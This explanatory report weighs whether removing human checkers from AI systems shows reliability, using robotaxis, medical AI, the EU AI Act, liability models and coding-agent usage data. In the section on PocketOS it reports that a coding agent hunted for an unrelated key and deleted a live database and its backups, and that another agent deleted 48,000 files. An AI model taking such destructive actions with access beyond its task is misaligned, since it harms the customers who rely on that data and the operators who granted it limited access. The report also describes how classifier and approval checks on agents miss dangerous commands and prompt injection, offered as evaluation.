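Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It tested its cars with safety drivers, who sat at the wheel ready to take over, and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It extended the service to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024.

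Waymo removed the drivers from its cars before crash records could show that the driverless cars were safer. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police in its first million driverless miles. A million miles is far too few to measure the rate of serious crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Phoenix have about one crash involving a serious injury or death per 10 million miles. Waymo would have needed about 30 million miles there without such a crash to be 95% confident that its cars did better. It also relied on indirect evidence, including reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well the car avoided collisions.

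The later record supports the decision. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had roughly 183 crashes with any injury, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers. Many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury to allow for them. It does not adjust the figure for serious injuries.

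An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

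These results apply only to certain driving conditions. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Within those limits, the service is now routine. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

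Waymo's cars still have human help. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as a confusing road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who advises it while the software stays in control. In February 2026 the company told US senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 of these assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, compared with at least one in each car previously.

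These assistants are people on call, in the first section's terms. They may never be alerted to a scene that a car misreads with full confidence, so the safety record depends mostly on the software.

### Cruise's permits and remote staff

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran cars with nobody inside, but used far more staff to support them. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that staff intervened to help a car every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that remote workers were assisting the cars only 2% to 4% of the time. Both statements could be true. A car travelling at 15 miles an hour takes ten to 20 minutes to cover that distance, so each intervention would last 12 to 48 seconds on average.

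The two staffing figures aren't directly comparable, because Cruise's includes other operations workers and Waymo's covers only remote assistants. But Cruise's case shows that a company can remove the driver without saving labour. A passenger who saw no driver could have thought the two companies' systems were equally independent.

Cruise lost its permission to operate after an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but the software hadn't recognised that someone was underneath. A person in the driver's seat would probably not have moved the car.

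California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by not properly disclosing the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. This fits the argument that careless deployment is bad business, although a regulator had to stop the cars.

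Nobody outside Cruise could have said with confidence whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 89 involving Waymo, counts that include cars with a safety driver. But only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the institute couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise.

### Tesla's monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in the front of each car as a safety monitor. The cars had nine crashes in six months that year, according to Transport Topics (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that the company began offering rides without monitors on 22 January 2026, in what its head of AI called "a few" of its vehicles.

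When Tesla first took safety monitors out of its robotaxis in Austin, it moved them to other cars. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes a passenger's video that shows staff following the robotaxi in other vehicles. This saved no labour, and the staff could do less in an emergency than they could from inside the robotaxi.

Hurd also describes a change to the driving software in Tesla's ordinary cars. The software used to hand control to the driver immediately after certain errors, but now it tries to recover by itself. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York without any human takeover, this feature came on twice and worked both times. Lifland expects this kind of self-correction to make AI reliable. But it also makes handovers a poorer measure of errors, because there are fewer of them when the software tries to recover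 by itself, whether or not the recovery is safe.

In July 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" meant any crash with an injury, this would be weak evidence of safety. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin, average drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and about 29% of the time they would have none by chance.

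Su (2026) reports for Tencent News that the total had reached nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September. Tesla had introduced the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), the US road safety regulator had recorded more than 40 incidents involving Tesla's robotaxis by mid-November, including eight Cybercab crashes. Four of those crashes involved driverless cars, and the other four involved versions with controls and a human supervisor.

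Most of these crashes were minor. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another driver hit a Cybercab from behind. But one crash led to hospital treatment, and another happened at 53 mph with the injuries listed as "unknown". The reports don't give the distance that each group of cars drove, so the equal split doesn't show whether supervision made a difference.

Unlike Waymo's assistants, Tesla's remote staff can take over the driving, and some of the crashes happened while they were doing so. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's newsletter, counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports. Loynds adds that every one ended in a collision. However, crash reports cover only crashes, so they would leave out any successful takeovers. Tesla would have to publish the total number of takeovers to show whether its remote operators make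 the cars safer.

### Aurora's observer

In trucking, a person returned to the driver's seat even though the software hadn't got worse. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, announced on 1 May 2025 that it had begun hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, though an observer rode in the back on some trips. About two weeks later it moved the observer to the driver's seat at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle.

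Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the observer wasn't needed for safety. The software still did all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong. Urmson had an interest in defending the technology, but neither company attributed the decision to a crash or a rise in errors.

The observer's move into the driver's seat in mid-May is better evidence about Aurora's relationship with PACCAR than about the reliability of Aurora's software. If an empty seat were the measure of reliability, the software would have become reliable at the start of May and unreliable again by the middle of the month. PACCAR's reputation was at stake whenever one of its trucks was on the road, while Aurora got most of the benefit from an empty driver's seat. PACCAR could therefore reasonably want more caution than Aurora, even if both agreed on the risk.

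### An eye test without a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant takes the pictures in an ordinary clinic, and the software decides, without a doctor's review, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

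In the primary care trial behind the authorisation, the software detected about 87% of patients who had more than a mild form of the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have more than a mild form. The software refers 87 of them and misses 13, and also refers about 81 patients who don't. Specialists then examine 168 patients instead of 1,000 and correct the false alarms, but nobody reviews the 832 patients the software clears.

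A miss rate of 13% is high for an unsupervised system, and many AI tools that doctors still check score better. But the alternative to the test was often no examination, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist. The disease also usually develops slowly, so next year's test may find a case that this year's missed. The software can reject photographs that are too poor to assess. The developer, IDx, agreed to accept liability for the system's performance, so family doctors could use the test without taking responsibility for a diagnosis outside their expertise.

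This case shows that a machine may need little general ability to work alone. IDx-DR checks one kind of photograph for one disease. It can't tell a patient why their vision is blurred or look for other eye diseases, so a doctor has to do both.

### Why radiologists stayed

Radiology had much more AI, but radiologists were not removed in a comparable way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, though he said it might take ten. The FDA has since cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, more than for any other medical specialty. In one experiment described in the previous section, AI did better than roughly three quarters of the radiologists.

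Yet demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, some 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies.

Errors are only part of the reason hospitals still need radiologists. Most tools look for a single condition, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, while a radiologist has to report anything important in the image. A hospital with 20 such tools would still need somebody to look for everything else. Radiologists also do other work. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so even a perfect image reader would have left almost two thirds of their work. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more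 scans.

Insurance and regulation also keep radiologists involved. Some malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and most of the FDA's clearances are for tools that assist a doctor. These rules may be sensible while the tools are narrow and unreliable, but they also mean that better accuracy alone wouldn't remove the radiologist.

Software can still take over narrow parts of a radiologist's job. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and passes the rest to a radiologist. A hospital can therefore automate many routine cases and still employ as many radiologists as before.

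### Legal duties to supervise

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

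Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Monitoring may be enough, and a person doesn't generally have to approve each step. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. As a rule, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

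Article 14 sets no error rate below which human oversight is no longer required, so if a European employer still had people reviewing its recruitment system in 2028, that would be little evidence that the system made many mistakes. The delay to the start date would not be evidence that AI had become safer either, since the Commission proposed it largely because technical standards weren't ready.

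Older laws can still require equipment for human operators simply because lawmakers assumed one would be present. American vehicle standards contain many requirements for controls and mirrors that only a human driver would use. On the day Tesla put the Cybercab into service, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of how the company had certified it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. If the agency objects, Tesla might have to add controls or seek an exemption, however well the software drives.

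### Who pays when an unsupervised system errs

A human supervisor can also share liability for accidents. The driver of an ordinary Tesla with its self-driving software on must watch the road and will often be at least partly responsible for a crash. When Tesla runs the same kind of software in a taxi without a human monitor, no driver shares that responsibility. The company saves the monitor's wage but takes on more of the liability, so it should remove the monitor only if it expects the extra claims to cost less than the wage. Waymo develops its own driving software and operates its own service, so it has little room to pass the cost to another company.

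In medicine and office work, one company usually builds the AI and another uses it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), a Toulouse conference paper from March, models which of them should pay. In the paper's model, an expert such as a surgeon uses an AI system's advice to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The advice is correct unless the AI is hallucinating, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, and the developer can pay to make the AI more accurate, but customers can't see how much the developer has spent.

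If the expert is liable, they bear the whole cost of a mistake, so they check the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile for everyone affected. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, since it pays no damages and can't charge more for accuracy that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may follow the advice carelessly because the developer will pay for any mistakes.

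In one of the paper's examples, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 to somebody else. If that harm occurs, the expert also loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and finds 80% of hallucinations. A liable expert checks advice to take the risk if the AI is sound between 14% and 89% of the time. Below 14%, the expert ignores the AI and chooses the safe option, and above 89%, the check costs more than it is worth. If the developer is liable instead, the expert never checks.

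Developer liability nevertheless becomes the better rule once the AI is sound about 65% of the time. The threat of damages then leads the developer to raise that figure to about 76%, which makes up for the lost checks. Between 65% and 89%, a change in the law could therefore end supervision that experts would otherwise have paid for and still leave society better off. The AI would improve because of the new law, so an outsider would be wrong to assume that checking had stopped because the AI had already improved.

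The law could also make the developer liable only if the expert had checked the AI's work. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, because experts check partly to escape liability. Under such a rule, hospitals could have doctors confirm results they had little reason to doubt. The rule also works only if a court can tell whether the doctor really checked.

Better supervisors can even make the AI worse. A developer that expects experts to catch most hallucinations also expects to pay less in damages, so it may spend less on preventing hallucinations. This and the other results depend on customers being unable to observe accuracy. If everyone could observe it, making the expert liable would produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment, because customers would pay more for a better system. Published error rates would therefore partly substitute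 for liability law. The model hasn't been fitted to real cases, and it assumes that victims receive full compensation, though many never do.

European law has moved towards holding producers liable. De Chiara and colleagues note that the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI and doesn't require victims to prove the producer was at fault. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to hold users of AI systems responsible. Hospitals and employers may therefore face less liability for unchecked errors than the EU once intended, while developers have more reason to prevent them.

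## How closely AI agents are supervised at work

Outsiders can't see whether anyone reads the code an AI agent writes, so the evidence on supervision in software and office work comes mostly from surveys and from the usage records of companies that sell the agents. The records are best for programming, where automated checks are quickly replacing human approval of each step an agent takes.

### Anthropic's usage records

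Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving steps to monitoring the agent.

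Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People who distrusted the agent may have given it up long before their 750th session. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply missing information or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

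The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. A user who waits for these questions is "on call" in the sense used in the first section.

Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would expect this pattern, in which people step in less as the AI improves. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded, and staff at an AI company may be unusually good at directing agents.

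Anthropic also examined 998,481 separate actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements too. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the 73% as an upper bound. But it can't see whether customers review the work afterwards, and they may do so for some of the other 27%.

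People were involved in 87% of the actions in very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are least involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to find.

The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring for an agent that takes many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent would have a 55% chance of taking at least one in a run of 100 actions. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as emailing customers, and a firm could require approval for those actions alone.

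A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about five for novices and 12 for experts.

Users with more expertise in the subject also got better results. By the study's strictest measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still succeeded by that measure. This fits Passi and Singh's claim that supervisors need to know the subject. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user whose session goes well may look more expert. The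 study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which account for a substantial share of use and probably get the least supervision.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

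As Anthropic acknowledges, these figures aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon measures a person's working time and a turn measures the agent's. If an agent worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, and the longest turns would already match METR's estimate.

The five-hour figure also applies only at a 50% success rate. At 80%, it would fall to about 20 to 75 minutes if the ratios METR found for three other models apply. A user who limits an agent to tasks of that length may have judged its reliability correctly and not be underusing it.

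The growth of the longest turns is better evidence. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were gradually giving existing models more autonomy. Users may also have been attempting harder tasks or using an improved version of the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users joined and people returned to work after the holidays, so the measure depends on who is using the agent and for what.

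Anthropic also cites the fall in interventions by its staff. That is weaker evidence for an overhang, because a better model would need less help even if people had given the old one as much autonomy as it could handle. The company also earns money when customers use its agents more, and nobody outside it can repeat the analysis. An overhang probably exists for some tasks, but these data don't establish how large it is.

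### From step approval to automated checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since a perfect checker would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. One permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

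The company's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It allows harmless actions such as reading files and sends riskier ones to a separate AI classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so the explanation can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to prompting the user for approval.

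Adding a human approver to this check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those.

Suppose, in the break-even formula, that a developer's time to consider a request costs 10 cents and a dangerous command does $1,000 of damage. Without auto mode, asking the developer is worthwhile if more than about one command in 1,360 is dangerous. Adding auto mode raises that threshold to one in 57. The automated check can therefore make step approval not worth the cost, even if the agent itself has not improved.

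The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and had little at stake. A developer whose customer database is at risk may check more carefully. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they appear to exercise judgement when decisions are larger and less frequent.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the experiment, because users chose their own settings and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

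In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A stricter first stage missed only 6.6% but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

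On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, though large enterprise customers still had to choose it. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds a check for users who switch from that setting, but removes one for users who had read every request carefully.

The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. But the testers had designed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who studied the current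 system might do better.

Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has adopted a similar system. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The system therefore interrupts people less, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of unsafe actions it catches. An automated checker can also be inconsistent, like the agent it checks. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that the classifier allowed six times and blocked four times, which usually meant that its instructions were unclear.

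### Shorter runs in other workplaces

Agents outside the main coding tools often have much less freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Developers of 60 agents in use or on trial reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes. For 68% of these agents the number was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five.

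The developers had mostly chosen these limits themselves. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but it cannot change the live system. Some teams used an AI judge to score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and audited a sample of the rest.

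This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that firms will find ways to control unreliable systems because doing so is profitable. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle. But they collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some teams also limited the number of steps to save time, so a short run doesn't always mean that a team distrusts its agent.

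*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is the software vendor Zafin's account of how its own agents worked on two of its codebases. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request (median two), mainly to steer, clarify and review. This is hard to compare with the 3.3 interventions per session at Anthropic, because a request and a session may involve very different amounts of work.

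### One engineer and 64 agents

One of the largest reductions in supervision per line of code came in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published that July, describes how he supervised about 64 copies of Claude at the busiest times. The work took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

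Sumner couldn't have read all the code. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would have taken him about 350 eight-hour days to read at ten seconds a line. Instead, two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner watched the process, read samples of the code and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, the agents began interfering with one another's unsaved work, so he barred them from using the commands that caused it.

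Sumner accepted the new version only after it had passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. Because the tests were written in a third language, they worked equally well on the old and new versions. The tests, which took years of human work, gave him something close to an answer key, which the developer of a new product wouldn't have.

The tests and the AI reviewers still missed at least 19 errors, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust removed it from the released version, so the feature worked only in the developers' version. By July, customers' copies of Claude Code were running the new code, as Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the program.

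Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before release, so the project is a favourable case. It still shows that one person can supervise a very large amount of AI work if thorough automatic tests already exist. An automated system now looks for faults around the clock and Claude proposes corrections, which people still review.

### An agent with too much access

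PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted it, along with backups, while working on a task in a test environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says that some of his customers can't operate without the software.

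According to an account on bubbles.town, the agent's login details didn't work, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for another access key and found one in an unrelated file. The key was meant for managing web addresses, but it also let the agent delete live data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards.

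Monitoring would hardly have helped, because a person watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another case in September, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in little more than 100 seconds. A person approving each step at PocketOS might have stopped the deletion, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

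Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of least privilege, which would have been more dependable. If the key had worked only for web addresses, the agent could have made the same bad decision without deleting anything. A single accident can't show how often agents make such errors.

### Firms that want people back

Some firms have become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

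The samples make it hard to know how much firms changed their minds. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two surveys questioned separate groups.

The two surveys probably reached different kinds of firms. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, though that alone doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped within this group, from 88% to 61%. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is unlikely that so many organisations adopted new tools that quickly.

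The 56% also combines the 32% of firms that already allowed some unreviewed changes by low-risk agents in August with the 24% that were working towards it. The total would have fallen if firms in the second group had dropped their plans, even if none in the first had restored human review.

The respondents had reason to be cautious, since 61% of those whose organisations test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. The failure rate per release could still be low. If each release had a 1% chance of such a failure, a firm with 100 releases a year would have a 63% chance of at least one.

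A better-documented reversal took place in customer service. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so customers could always speak to a person.

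Klarna's assistant went on answering most enquiries, and the company didn't announce that people would check its replies. Klarna had restored a way for dissatisfied customers to reach a person, but a customer who believes a wrong answer, as Air Canada's passenger did, has no reason to use it.

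## What the removal of supervision shows, and what evidence would decide

A company's decision to stop having people check an AI system doesn't show that the system is transformative. The system may not be reliable, because companies also remove people for other reasons. Even if it is reliable in that job, it may not have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Automatic lifts worked reliably without operators but didn't transform the economy.

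### Other reasons to remove a supervisor

The task may be so narrow that a machine needs little general ability to do it alone, as with the eye test that looks for one disease in one kind of photograph. Errors may also do so little harm that checking isn't worthwhile even when they are frequent.

Sometimes other people bear the losses from errors, as when an employer's software wrongly rejects job applicants. Supervision may also continue out of sight, as when Tesla moved its safety monitors from its robotaxis to cars that followed them. Or the checks may have achieved little. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a company that stopped relying on such approvals would lose little safety.

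A company may also dismiss its human checkers simply to cut costs. The savings in wages appear in its next accounts, while losses from missed errors may take years to appear. A manager who has to save money this quarter may therefore drop a check that saves more money than it costs, even if the company will eventually bear the whole loss.

### How much a removal should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is transformative, and a 90% chance that its owner would remove the checkers if it were. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be transformative, and 90 of those would lose their checkers. How strongly a removal suggests that a system is transformative also depends on how often owners would remove the checkers from the other 900. If they would do so 60% of the time, for the reasons above, that adds 540 removals, and only 90 of the 630 removals,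 or 14%, would involve a transformative system. If they would do so only 5% of the time, that adds 45 removals, and 90 out of 135, or 67%, would involve a transformative system.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the belief before the removal, *r* the chance of removal if the system is transformative, and *s* the chance of removal if it isn't, the belief afterwards is

*b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *s*)

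With *b* at 10% and *r* at 90%, the result depends on *s*:

| Chance of removal if the AI is not transformative | Belief that it is transformative, after removal |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 91% |

Even when each explanation is unlikely, the chance that at least one applies can be high. If each of the six reasons above had an independent 14% chance of leading to a removal, at least one would do so about 60% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, each would need a chance of less than 1%. An observer who has ruled out only cost-cutting has therefore learned rather little.

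Further removals are useful evidence only if they have separate causes. If ten companies independently removed the checkers from the same system, the belief would rise from 10% to 87%, even with *s* at 60%. But if all ten were copying a competitor or responding to the same change in the law, their decisions would provide little more evidence than a single removal.

The 90% figure is also debatable, because systems could be transformative together even under close supervision. If owners were just as likely to keep the checkers on a transformative system as on any other, removing them would be no evidence, and the belief would stay at 10%.

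### When the law requires supervision

The same reasoning applies when the checkers stay. Suppose first that the law leaves the decision to the owner. On the figures above, with *s* at 60%, owners would keep checkers on 10 of the 100 transformative systems and on 360 of the 900 others. Someone who saw the checkers stay should therefore lower their probability that the system is transformative from 10% to 2.7%.

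Suppose the law requires checkers, and owners keep them on 95 of the 100 transformative systems and 891 of the 900 others. The owners of the other 14 have exemptions or are breaking the law. Seeing checkers on a system should then lower the belief that it is transformative only from 10% to 9.6%. Their presence is mostly evidence about the law, and only weak evidence that the system isn't transformative or that the AI still makes many errors.

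How often checkers change the AI's decisions, and whether they are right to, would be more informative. If they change one decision in 50 and are usually right, the AI still needs them. If they have changed nothing in a year, either the AI makes very few errors or they are missing them, and their employer could plant errors to find out which. Hiring more checkers than the law requires is also better evidence that an employer doubts the AI than hiring the minimum. For example, European law generally requires two people to confirm each remote identification, so if a police force used four, the extra two would suggest that it doubted the software.

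### Which removals would be informative

Removing human supervision is strong evidence of a system's general ability when other explanations for the removal don't fit. For that, the system must do a broad range of work in which errors are serious. The company using it must be liable for the full damage, including damage to outsiders, and have no staff watching remotely or correcting the results later. The earlier checks must also have worked, as shown by reviewers catching a high share of planted errors.

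The removal would also have to last long enough for losses to appear. The time needed depends on the volume of work and how quickly people find errors. In the first section's $40,000 job, it takes about 19,000 error-free cases to show that checking can stop. At 100 cases a day, that would take more than six months, and longer if some errors were found only in the next annual audit.

An accounting firm could meet all these conditions if it let one AI system audit banks, builders and hospitals without a partner reviewing the work, accepted full liability, and saw no rise in claims over several years. Waymo's driverless cars meet some of them. Crashes are serious, the company bears much of the cost, and the service has run since 2020. But the cars do one kind of work on roads that Waymo has mapped, and remote assistants are still on duty. Waymo's removal of drivers and its crash record since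 then are therefore good evidence that its software drives well, but weak evidence of transformative AI.
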